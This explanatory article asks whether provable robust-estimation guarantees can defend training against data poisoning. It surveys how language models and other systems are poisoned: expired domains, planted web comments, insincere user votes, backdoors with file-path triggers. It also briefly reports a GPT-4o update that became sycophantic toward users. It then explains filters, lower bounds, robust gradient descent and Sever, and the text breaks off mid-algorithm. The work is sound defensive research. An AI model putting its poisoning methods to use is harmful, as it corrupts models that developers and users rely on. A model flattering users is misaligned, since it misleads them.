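# Can provable robust estimation guarantees defend training against data poisoning?

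## What is data poisoning, and what could a guarantee against it promise?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants, without having to touch the model itself. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. Work on spam filters followed two years later. Today people worry most about large language models, which learn from far more text than anyone could read.

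Few of the many defences against data poisoning come with a proof. Cryptographers can often prove that a system is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore adopt defences because they appear to work, and a cleverer attack may defeat them, which is why a theorem is appealing. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. It began with John Tukey's 1960 survey of sampling from contaminated distributions and Peter Huber's 1964 paper on robustly estimating the centre of a distribution. Its modern algorithmic branch supplies methods that run fast even when each data point has thousands of coordinates and an adversary has picked the bad points.

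### How a model learns, and who can reach the data

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training starts from random values. The training program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model does on each (the loss), and works out what small change to the parameters would reduce that loss fastest. The direction and size of the change that one example asks for is its per-example gradient. The program averages these over the batch, moves the parameters a small step accordingly, and goes on to the next batch. With θ for the parameters, η for the step size and gᵢ for the change that example i asks for, one step on a batch of b examples is

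θ_new = θ_old + η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

An attacker's data can affect training only through that average. One example in a batch of a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight, but the formula doesn't limit the size or direction of its gᵢ. The attacker's examples can also all push the average in the same direction, while the honest ones partly cancel out.

Developers of language models run this procedure in stages, on different data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says the resulting model tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text contained, including harmful ones. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as ideal responses "written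 by humans or existing models". In the last stage, preference training, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the answers they liked more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the ratings, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

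Pretraining is the training stage most open to outsiders. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes outsiders who leave corrupted data on the web for bots to harvest from those who can send samples directly to whoever assembles the dataset. Pretraining is exposed to the first kind. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and when the domain behind an address expires, anyone who buys it can replace the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated that $60 spent on expired domains would have given the researchers control of 0.01% of the images in either of two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Wikipedia editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do so preserves it permanently. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers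 of all ten datasets they examined, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks.

Closing holes of that kind still leaves the ordinary web, where anyone can write. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most pretraining corpora draw on, and found comment platforms on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planting comments. About 72% of the planted text survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of what survived passed the language and quality filters that developers apply. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of documents a commenter could reach, 0.13%, which is about twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. That figure is an upper limit that assumes someone comments everywhere they can, and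 it doesn't measure how much poison is on the web now.

Sources disagree about how exposed supervised fine-tuning is to poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat all data used after pretraining as privately curated and usually safe. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that organisations typically rely on crowdsourced or open-source instruction data that they struggle to vet. Both are probably right, but about different developers. A large laboratory can commission its own examples, while a small company is more likely to download a public dataset.

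In preference training, anyone with an account can influence the model if the developer learns from users' votes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the one that had been holding flattery in check. This happened without an attack, which suggests that users might also change a model's behaviour deliberately by voting insincerely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed on 7-billion-parameter models that a user who could only prompt and vote could plant false facts and insecure coding habits.

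### What the attacker wants

The crudest attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking mail its owner wanted. Poison Fountain, a current project described in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026), has the same aim on a larger scale. It asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers an endless supply of code with bugs in it. The drawback for the attacker is that standard performance measures usually reveal such general damage, as Vassilev and colleagues note, although a developer who discovers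 it after a long training run has already paid for the run.

An attacker can instead change the output on a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues also described a focused attack that kept a victim from receiving particular emails. Such an attack can have little effect on the model's other outputs. In one run, Hillel and colleagues inserted false statements directly into a preference dataset of 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. The trained model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a short test of general knowledge fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

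The remaining aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, pattern or context. The first demonstration, BadNets in 2017, put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's class. Vassilev and colleagues say a backdoor attacker needs to control both the training data and the later input, since somebody has to present the trigger. This requirement is less restrictive than it was, because the victim may now supply the trigger unknowingly. Hu and colleagues built a backdoor into an agent (a model that runs commands on a computer), and its trigger was a kind of file path that the victim's own machine might well contain. Their poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 58.5% after pretraining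 at 4 billion parameters, compared with 58.3% for the clean models.

The distinction between a chosen input and a trigger is not sharp. A question about a company is a chosen input if users ask it anyway, but it works as a trigger if the attacker has to insert the company's name into the conversation. For judging defences, it matters more to distinguish both from general damage, because only general damage changes the model's average performance.

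### What a proof can cover

A theorem about poisoning has to name something the attacker cannot do, and researchers have picked different things to name.

A *parameter guarantee* bounds how far the attacker can move the model's parameters. Let θ* be the parameters that training on clean data would produce, θ̂ the parameters that the defended training procedure finds, and ε the contamination fraction, which is the share of the training data that the adversary controls. The guarantee is that the distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ is at most some quantity that shrinks as ε does. This is a natural guarantee to want when the goal is to estimate the parameters themselves, such as an average or the coefficients of a regression. It suits neural networks less well, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of parameters but not the function the network computes.

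A *clean-risk guarantee* bounds the model's loss rather than the error in its parameters. Clean risk, R(θ), is the average loss on fresh data from the uncontaminated distribution, and the theorem has the form R(θ̂) ≤ R(θ*) + (a term that shrinks with ε). For most purposes, a developer would call a model with low clean risk a good model.

A *prediction certificate* is a proof that the model's answer to one particular input would have been the same for every training set that differs from the actual one in at most k examples. So if the attacker controlled no more than k examples, the model would have given the same answer after training on clean data. That answer may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the mistake.

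Surveys tend to group error bounds and certificates together. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, lists robust-estimation work by Diakonikolas and colleagues next to a partitioning method by Levine and Feizi under training-time defences, although the first provides error bounds and the second provides certificates. A hypothetical spam filter shows why the distinction is useful.

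Suppose the filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the distinct words in a message, and sends the message to the spam folder if the total is above zero. The provider retrains it on 100,000 messages that users have labelled. An attacker opens some accounts, sends them 100 harmless notes containing the made-up word "zorbelline", and marks every note as legitimate. The contamination fraction is 0.1%. After retraining, "zorbelline" has a weight of −6 instead of the 0 it would have had with clean data, and no other weight has changed noticeably.

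The provider now tests the filter on fresh, genuine mail. It is still right 99% of the time, as it was before the poisoning, because nobody writes "zorbelline". A clean-risk guarantee therefore holds, however tight it is. Then the attacker sends out a scam letter with "zorbelline" at the bottom. The letter's ordinary words add up to +4, enough for the spam folder, but "zorbelline" brings the total down to −2, and the letter lands in the inbox. A filter trained on clean data would have caught it. Changing 100 training examples flipped the answer, so no valid certificate for that letter could have covered 100 changes.

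Whether a parameter guarantee would have helped depends on how small an error it guarantees. If the letter has 25 distinct words, an error of length r in the list of weights can shift its score by at most r times the square root of 25, or 5r. A proof that r stays below 0.8 would therefore have kept the letter in the spam folder. A proof that r stays below 8 would have been correct, since the actual error was 6, but it would not have helped. Parameter guarantees can protect single outputs if they are tight enough for the model and input in question, but that is hard to achieve for a model with billions of parameters.

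Theorems in robust statistics mostly bound the error in the parameters or the clean risk. The attacks that language model developers fear most change particular outputs without changing average performance. Do these bounds give any protection against such attacks?

### A share of the data, or a number of examples

Part of the difficulty is that robust statistics measures the adversary by the fraction ε of examples it controls, while certificates use an absolute number of examples, the k in the definition. If the attacker controls m examples out of n, then ε = m/n. The formal contamination models differ mainly in whether the attacker may add points or replace them, and whether it does so before or after seeing the clean ones.

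Whether poison is measured as a share of the data or as a number of documents matters only when the size of the dataset changes. Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents are 0.025% of a corpus of a million documents and 0.000025% of a corpus of a billion. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, growth protects the developer, because the attacker has to write a thousand times as many documents to poison the larger corpus. If it needs a fixed number, growth gives no protection and may even help the attacker, since a bigger crawl includes more places where strangers can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports evidence for the fixed number, at least for the backdoors tested.

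As the corpus grows and the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, ε shrinks, and a bound that shrinks with it eventually allows the attacker almost no influence. If the backdoor still works, either training does not meet the theorem's assumptions or the theorem bounds a quantity the attacker didn't need to change, such as the filter's accuracy on genuine mail.

Comparing fractions also requires knowing the unit and the training stage each one refers to. Hu and colleagues set their poison budget as a share of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, whereas Graf and colleagues' 0.13% is a share of documents. A short comment on a long page can poison a document while adding very few tokens. The stage matters even more. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000, the same 250 examples make ε 2.5%, a hundred times their share of a million pretraining documents.

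## How can a mean be estimated when an adversary controls part of the data?

Poisoned examples affect training only by shifting an average, so the simplest version of the defender's problem is to estimate a mean, with no model involved. An analyst has n data points, each a list of d numbers. An adversary controls a fraction ε of them, and the analyst wants to estimate the mean μ of the distribution the rest came from. The problem is to determine how close to μ the estimate can get.

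If no data are corrupted and the variance is 1 in every direction, the average is within a constant multiple of √(d/n) of μ, and no other method improves on that rate. But an adversary who controls even one point can move the average arbitrarily far from μ by moving that point far enough away, as Kamath (2025) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*.

### What the adversary can do

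In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, the adversary can add data but can neither see nor remove anyone else's. Each point comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution N of the adversary's choosing, so the analyst's sample follows the mixture

P = (1 − ε) · D + ε · N

Most recent theorems allow a more capable adversary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses the strong contamination model throughout. In this model, n clean points are drawn first. The adversary then inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points. The remaining clean points are called inliers, and the replacements are called outliers whether or not they look unusual.

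Real poisoners have some of each adversary's powers. Someone who posts comments for a crawler to pick up only adds text, mostly without knowing what else the crawl will collect. The buyer of an expired domain replaces existing images and can study the rest of the dataset before choosing the replacements. A guarantee against the strong adversary covers both attacks.

No guarantee is possible without some assumption about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example on the number line. Suppose a distribution has mean x, produces the value x with probability ε, and otherwise never produces the same value twice. With clean data, an analyst can find the mean by waiting for a value to repeat. But the adversary can delete every copy of x, and then the sample gives no indication of the mean.

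### The smallest possible error

Even with a good assumption, the error does not go to zero as the sample grows. If two Gaussians have variance 1 and means that differ by order ε, only about ε of their probability doesn't overlap. Whichever one generates the clean data, the adversary can use its share of the data to add points where the other has more probability, so that both cases produce exactly the same mixture. The analyst then cannot tell which mean is right, however much data there is, and may be wrong by order ε.

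The limit gets worse when the analyst knows less about the tails, because rare extreme points can shift the mean substantially. Suppose the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. A clean distribution may then place a fraction ε of its probability at distance σ/√ε, since this adds ε · σ²/ε = σ² to the variance. Those points move the mean by ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε. The adversary can delete them, or add similar points to a distribution that has none, and the analyst cannot detect either change.

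The table gives the limits under four assumptions, with the unknown constants set to 1. A sub-gaussian distribution has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

| What the analyst knows about the clean data | Smallest possible error | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Sub-gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.0003 |
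| Bounded fourth moments, variance 1 in every direction | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ | 0.01σ |

A finite sample adds the usual √(d/n) term to the contamination error, and only that term shrinks as data accumulate. The assumption also matters more as poisoned data get rarer. At 1% contamination, the contamination error is ten times as large under the weakest assumption as under the strongest, and at 0.01% it is a hundred times as large.

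### Why medians fail in many dimensions

When each data point is a single number, the median is a nearly complete solution. An adversary who controls 1% of a Gaussian sample can move the median only from the 50th percentile of the clean data to about the 51st, a shift of 0.025 standard deviations, however extreme the planted values are.

Now let the data have d = 10,000 coordinates, with variance 1 in every direction and ε still at 1%. A typical clean point lies about 100 from the mean, because 10,000 squared deviations averaging about 1 add up to about 10,000, whose square root is 100. The adversary puts all its outliers at distance 100 from μ in the same direction v. They are no farther out than a typical clean point, so a rule that discards unusually distant points discards none of them. The outliers shift the average by 1% of 100, or 1.

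Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't help. If v points equally along all 10,000 coordinates, every outlier is 1 above the mean in each coordinate, which moves each coordinate's median up by about 0.0127. The resulting estimate is √10,000 · 0.0127 = 1.27 away from the true mean, slightly farther than the plain average.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Each data point pulls on it with the same force at any distance, but outliers can still shift it because the clean points lie about 100 away in all directions and their pulls nearly cancel. When the estimate has moved a distance t along v, each clean point pulls it back with only t/100 of its force. The outliers supply 1% of the total force, all in the same direction, so they keep moving the estimate until t reaches about 1. In general, both medians can err by order ε√d, and Kamath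 notes that this remains true with unlimited data.

John Tukey proposed a median that does work. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. Its error on Gaussian data is of order √(d/n) + ε, the best possible. But it is NP-hard to compute, so nobody expects to find a method whose running time stays manageable as d grows. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a substitute that takes a one-dimensional median along each of many closely spaced directions, but its running time grows like 2^d, which has over 3,000 digits when d = 10,000. Kamath quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that none of the then-recent proposals seemed practical even for a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

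### Outliers that matter raise the variance

Two groups overcame this obstacle at the same time in 2016. Lai, Rao and Vempala found a fast method whose error grows only with √log d, a factor of about 3 when d is 10,000. The method discards the most extreme points, then finds the half of all directions in which the data vary least. Outliers cannot have shifted the average much in those directions, so the method keeps the average there and repeats the procedure on the other half. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found a method whose error from contamination does not depend on d, in a paper whose full version is *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2019).

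Outliers can shift the mean substantially only if they lean in a common direction, which raises the variance in that direction. In the example, a clean point's length of 100 is spread over 10,000 directions, so along v it typically lies within a few units of the clean mean. The outliers lie 100 units from the clean mean along v. The variance along v is therefore about 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 0.99 · 100² ≈ 100, compared with 1 for clean data. Measuring the variance along v reveals an attack that no distance check could catch.

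The analyst doesn't know v, but can compute the direction in which the data vary most. The covariance matrix gives the variance in every direction. Its top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and its top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. A standard computation finds both, which avoids Tukey's infeasible search over all directions. Medians have no equivalent shortcut.

The adversary could instead scatter its outliers at distance 100 in random directions. They would then be indistinguishable from clean points, but they would also cancel one another out and barely move the mean. The analyst therefore only has to find outliers that together shift the mean in one direction.

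### Stability and the eigenvalue lemma

Turning this into a theorem first requires a condition on the clean data. Deletion makes this difficult because an adversary can shift the mean without adding any suspicious points. For example, removing the top 1% of a Gaussian sample along some direction lowers the mean in that direction by 0.027 standard deviations. The condition must therefore ensure that deleting a small fraction of the clean points moves their mean only slightly, whatever the direction.

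Diakonikolas and Kane call a set S of clean points (ε, δ)-stable if two inequalities hold for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and every subset S′ that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

1. | average over S′ of v·(x − μ) | ≤ δ
2. | average over S′ of (v·(x − μ))² − 1 | ≤ δ²/ε

In words, removing up to a fraction ε of the points changes the mean by at most δ and the variance by at most δ²/ε in any direction. The definition assumes that the clean data has variance 1 in every direction, and a linear rescaling handles any other known covariance. For a very large Gaussian sample and ε = 1%, δ is about 0.027. The variance bound determines this value, because deleting the 1% of points farthest from the mean, counting both sides together, lowers the variance from 1 to 0.925.

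Large enough ordinary samples are stable with high probability. A sub-gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction needs a sample of order d/ε² for δ of order ε√log(1/ε). If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, order d/ε points suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for δ of order √ε. In this case, stability includes only the upper half of the second inequality, since the variance may be smaller than 1. These values of δ match the smallest possible errors in the table.

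The central lemma is about a stable set S after the adversary has replaced a fraction ε of it. Call the corrupted set T, and let μ_T be its average. If the top eigenvalue of T's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, then

‖μ_T − μ‖ ≤ O(δ + √(ελ))

where O(·) hides a constant factor. So if the data show no direction of excess variance, their plain average is accurate, and the analyst can check this without knowing μ or which points are bad. It certifies an average, which is a different thing from a certificate for a single prediction.

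The proof takes a few lines. Split T into the surviving clean points, with mean μ_S′, and the outliers, with mean μ_O, and let Δ be the distance between these two means. Along the line that joins them, the variance of T has three parts:

variance of T = (1 − ε) · (variance of clean points) + ε · (variance of outliers) + ε(1 − ε) · Δ²

By assumption, the left side is at most 1 + λ. By stability, the clean points' variance is at least roughly 1 − δ²/ε, and the outliers' variance cannot be negative. The last term is therefore at most about λ + δ²/ε, so the gap Δ between the two means is at most of order √(λ/ε) + δ/ε. The average of T is μ_S′ plus εΔ, which is at most of order √(ελ) + δ. Since μ_S′ is within about δ of μ by stability, the average of T is within order √(ελ) + δ of μ.

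### The filter

When the top eigenvalue is too large, its eigenvector gives a direction in which to look for the corrupted points. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows.

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the top eigenvalue and its direction v.
3. If the eigenvalue is below 1 plus a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the average.
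4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along v.
5. Find a cut-off beyond which there are clearly more points than a Gaussian's tail would put there, remove everything beyond it, and go back to step 1.

A suitable cut-off always exists, because clean points cannot account for the excess variance, and the outliers are so few that they can produce it only by lying far out. Diakonikolas and Kane choose the cut-off so that more than two thirds of the points beyond it are outliers. The filter may also remove some clean points, but it removes more than twice as many outliers. Since there are only εn outliers, it loses fewer than εn/2 clean points in total, and the stability condition allows for a loss of that size.

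In the example, a sample of order d/ε² is about a hundred million points, a million of them outliers. On the first pass, the average is about 1 away from μ along v. In that direction, clean points lie at most about 6 from μ and the outliers lie 100 from it, so any cut-off in the wide gap between them removes all the outliers and no clean points. On the second pass, the top eigenvalue is about 1.02, above 1 only because of sampling noise, so the filter stops.

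An adversary who knows the method would place the outliers closer to the mean. Outliers at distance s along v shift the mean by εs and raise the variance along v by about εs². To stay below an allowance of ε log(1/ε), which is 0.046 at 1%, they have to keep s below √log(1/ε) ≈ 2.1. The shift is then at most 0.021, as in the second row of the table. The guaranteed error is therefore of order 0.02, compared with about 1 for the average and the simple medians. Using 40,000 coordinates and four times as many points would double the damage to the average but leave the filter's guarantee unchanged.

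However, all of the cautious adversary's million outliers remain in the dataset. The filter is guaranteed to estimate the mean accurately, but it can leave outliers in the data, so that guarantee doesn't ensure that it will remove poison from a training set.

For data with heavier tails, where the analyst knows only a bound on the variance, there is no Gaussian tail to compare with, so no cut-off is clearly right. A randomised filter instead scores each point by its squared distance from the average along v, sets the scores of all but the top fraction ε to zero, and removes each point with probability proportional to its score. On average it removes at least as many outliers as inliers. With probability at least two thirds it never removes too many clean points, and the final error is of order √ε. In experiments that Diakonikolas and Kane cite, it usually needed only a few rounds on real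 data. A deterministic variant that gradually lowers the points' weights can need as many as εn rounds, which would be a million here.

Projecting onto the top eigenvector to remove outliers predates these algorithms. Klivans, Long and Servedio used this technique in 2009 to learn linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted examples. They required their filter to remove only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. The newer algorithms achieve dimension-free error partly because they accept losing some clean points.

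### Estimating the covariance

The filter needs to know what variance is normal. In the example, a variance of 100 was suspicious only because the analyst knew it should be 1. Suppose instead that the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, and suppose the clean data in fact hardly vary along v. Outliers at distance 10 then raise the variance along v to about 1, which looks normal, and they shift the mean by 0.1 instead of 0.02.

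One remedy is to estimate the covariance robustly first, which is itself a mean estimation problem. If X is a data point from a distribution with mean zero, the distribution's covariance matrix Σ is the mean of XXᵀ, the table of products of all pairs of X's coordinates. The analyst can therefore treat each sample's table as a data point with d² entries and filter these points. If the mean isn't zero, the analyst can first subtract samples from each other in pairs. The differences have mean zero, but this doubles both the covariance and the contamination fraction.

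Filtering the tables requires a bound on their variance, and the variance of products of two coordinates depends on fourth moments. A distribution with bounded covariance can have infinite fourth moments, so the covariance bound that sufficed for the mean is not enough here. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore require the fourth moments to be bounded in terms of the covariance. Under that condition, the relative error is of order √ε.

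For a Gaussian, a formula gives the fourth moments in terms of Σ. The analyst doesn't know Σ, but can start from an upper bound and refine it. Twice the ordinary sample covariance is a safe upper bound, because outliers can inflate the sample covariance a great deal but can barely reduce it. An upper bound on Σ gives an upper bound on the variance of the tables, which allows a first round of filtering. The filtered data give a better estimate of Σ, which allows another round. After a few rounds the relative error is of order √ε. A second series of rounds uses the lighter tails of Gaussian products to reduce the error to order ε log(1/ε), which is 0.046 when ε is 1%.

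After estimating Σ, the analyst rescales the data to variance 1 in every direction and estimates the mean as before. The 2016 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues recovers an arbitrary Gaussian in this way from about d²/ε² samples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, that is 10¹² samples, 10,000 times as many as estimating the mean alone required.

### What efficient algorithms cannot do

The filter's error on Gaussian data is ε√log(1/ε), slightly more than the ε that the Tukey median achieves. To find out whether a fast algorithm could close the gap, theorists study statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages. In each query, the algorithm specifies a bounded function and receives its average over the data distribution, correct to within a tolerance τ. It can use earlier answers to choose later queries. Answering one query takes about 1/τ² samples. Filters are statistical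 query algorithms, as are most standard methods in machine learning.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved that the filter is essentially the best efficient statistical query algorithm against an adversary who can both add and delete data. A statistical query algorithm needs more than polynomial time to improve on the filter's error of ε√log(1/ε) by a factor of any fixed power of log(1/ε). The same limit applies to estimating the covariance with error ε log(1/ε), even when one measures the error only in the worst direction.

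In their proof, the adversary alters the data along a single hidden direction. The data are exactly Gaussian in every other direction, and the outliers make the first m moments (mean, variance and so on) along the hidden direction match a Gaussian's too. Checking those moments therefore cannot reveal the direction. The moments of order m + 1 do differ, but in d dimensions there are about d^(m+1) of them to check. Guessing the direction at random is no better, because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, so a guess would almost certainly miss.

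For the mean, this barrier applies only when the adversary can delete data. In Huber's model, where the adversary can only add data, a polynomial-time algorithm reaches error of order ε. The difference is small in practice, because the factor √log(1/ε) is only 2.1 when ε is 1% and 3.7 when ε is one in a million.

The number of samples is a more serious problem. On the order of d samples are enough in principle to learn the covariance of a corrupted d-dimensional Gaussian to within a factor of two in every direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that a statistical query algorithm using noticeably fewer than d² samples needs a running time exponential in a power of d, and this time the result also holds in Huber's model. With 10,000 coordinates, this is the difference between roughly 10,000 samples and 100 million.

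These results are strong evidence about efficient algorithms in general but not proof, since they may not apply to an algorithm that uses individual points. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) give an example from another problem, recovering a hidden pattern from a noisy four-way array with side p. Statistical query algorithms need at least order p³ samples for this problem, while an efficient spectral method succeeds with about p². They also warn that not every polynomial-time algorithm is usable. Sum-of-squares methods, which theorists often use to improve on filters, can need around a petabyte of memory for a problem with 100 variables.

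### Working with less prior knowledge

The 2016 algorithms require the analyst to know a lot in advance, including the covariance, how heavy the tails are and how large ε may be. Later work has tried to remove these requirements one at a time.

Knowledge of the tails is no longer necessary. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyse methods that reweight points instead of deleting them. Every point starts with weight 1/n, and each round lowers the weight of points that lie far out along the current top eigenvector. No weight may rise above 1/(n − k), where k is slightly more than the number of outliers the analyst allows for, so the method can never concentrate on a handful of points. If the covariance is known, or is the same in every direction, the error is of order

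√(tr(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖ · log(1/β)/n) + ν_p · ε^(1 − 1/p)

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance over all coordinates, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, β is the probability that the method fails, and ν_p is the size of the p-th moment in the worst direction. The bound holds for every p ≥ 2 for which the p-th moment is finite, so the analyst benefits from light tails without having to know about them. The dimension d no longer appears in the sampling term, which is about the same size for data with 10,000 coordinates that vary appreciably in only 50 directions as for data with about 50 coordinates.

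Knowledge of the covariance is harder to do without. When the covariance is unknown and the variance differs between directions, the bound of Oliveira and colleagues gains a term √(ε‖Σ‖), which is the σ√ε from the last row of the table. Light tails then no longer reduce the contamination error, which is back at 0.1 in the example instead of 0.02. Lower bounds suggest that no efficient statistical query algorithm can remove this term with substantially fewer than d² samples. Sum-of-squares methods can remove it under a stronger condition on the moments, but the number of samples they need grows like d to a multiple of p.

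These reweighting methods must also be limited to removing less than a third of the weight, since above that they can converge to an arbitrarily bad answer. Poisoners of large datasets control far less than a third of the data. The fastest known algorithm, due to Dong, Hopkins and Li, takes about n·d time up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly how long it takes to read the data. However, its accuracy is optimal only when nothing is assumed about the clean data beyond a bound on its variance, and it may still be too slow for a model with billions of parameters.

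The contamination fraction itself is what a developer is least likely to know. For Gaussian data with known covariance in Huber's model, this makes no difference to the estimate, because efficient algorithms get within order √(d/n) + ε of the mean without being told ε. It makes a large difference to what the analyst can say about the estimate. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, asked for a region that contains the true mean with high probability whenever ε is at most 5%, and that shrinks when the actual contamination is lower. The smallest such region has a width of order

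1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

Halving ε halves the contamination error in the estimate, but reducing ε from 1% to one in a hundred million only halves the second term of the width. The first term remains even when the data are perfectly clean, because data that look clean might come from a Gaussian with a different mean plus 5% of outliers arranged to hide the difference. The region is also hard to compute. A statistical query algorithm that achieves width 1/√m needs either exponentially many queries or a number of samples that grows like d raised to a multiple of m.

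The analyst can always quote the error bound for the 5% limit, however little of the data is actually poisoned. To use any of these theorems, a developer would likewise have to start by setting a limit on the share of the data an attacker could control, based on something other than the data itself. The error bound holds only if the attacker's actual share is within that limit.

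## How is robust estimation turned into robust training?

Each training step moves the parameters against the average gradient of the examples' losses, scaled by the step size, so it uses the data only to estimate a mean. Moving against the average gradient over the entire clean distribution would lower clean risk fastest. A developer with only a partly contaminated sample faces the mean-estimation problem again, with per-example gradients in place of data points, and can make the step robust by using a robust estimate of their mean.

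### Robust gradient descent

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, built a training method on this idea. At each step it computes every example's gradient at the current parameters and then applies the update

θ_new = θ_old − η · RobustMean(∇ℓ₁, …, ∇ℓ_n)

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the update subtracts it, and gᵢ = −∇ℓᵢ points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They used the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala to estimate the robust mean, though other robust estimators would also work. Their proof uses a fresh portion of the data for each step, so that the current parameters never depend on the examples used in that step. They regard this as a convenience for the proof and think practical versions can probably drop it.

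Even a robust mean is slightly wrong, and thousands of slightly wrong steps could carry the model a long way. The proof rules this out for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards like a bowl, at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. Such a loss has a single minimum θ*, and every exact step of a suitable size brings the parameters closer to it by at least a fixed proportion. The error of the robust gradient has to stay below

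α · ‖θ − θ*‖ + β

The allowance grows with the distance from θ* because gradients vary more when the model fits poorly. In linear regression, for instance, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by the model's error on it, so large errors spread the gradients out.

Suppose a step with the exact gradient would reach θ* immediately, and the robust gradient errs by up to 0.1 · ‖θ − θ*‖ + 0.1, roughly what an error of order √ε means at 1% contamination. A model that starts at distance 10 is then at most 1.1 from θ* after one step, 0.21 after two and 0.121 after three, and the bound settles at 0.111. The error stays bounded because each step also shrinks the error left by earlier steps. But α, the coefficient on the distance, rises with ε, and if it is too large, a step's error can cancel its progress. In simulations by Prasad and colleagues, convergence slowed as contamination rose,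 until the algorithm no longer moved from its starting point.

Robust gradient descent worked well at 10% contamination. On simulated regression data, its parameter error stayed near 0.1 as the number of features grew, while the error of every competing method increased. In a classification test, outliers with flipped labels made ordinary logistic regression misclassify nearly all of the clean test data.

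### Sever trains first and filters afterwards

Filtering at every step is expensive, since each filter needs the gradients of all the examples and their direction of greatest variance. It is also mostly wasted effort. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, observed that few of the repeated filterings remove any points. Their algorithm, also called Sever, therefore trains the model to the end before it looks for outliers:

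1. Run the ordinary training procedure on the current examples to get parameters θ.
2. Compute each example's gradient gᵢ at θ and subtract the average gradient ḡ. Stack the results in a matrix with a row for each example and a column for each parameter.
3. Compute the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
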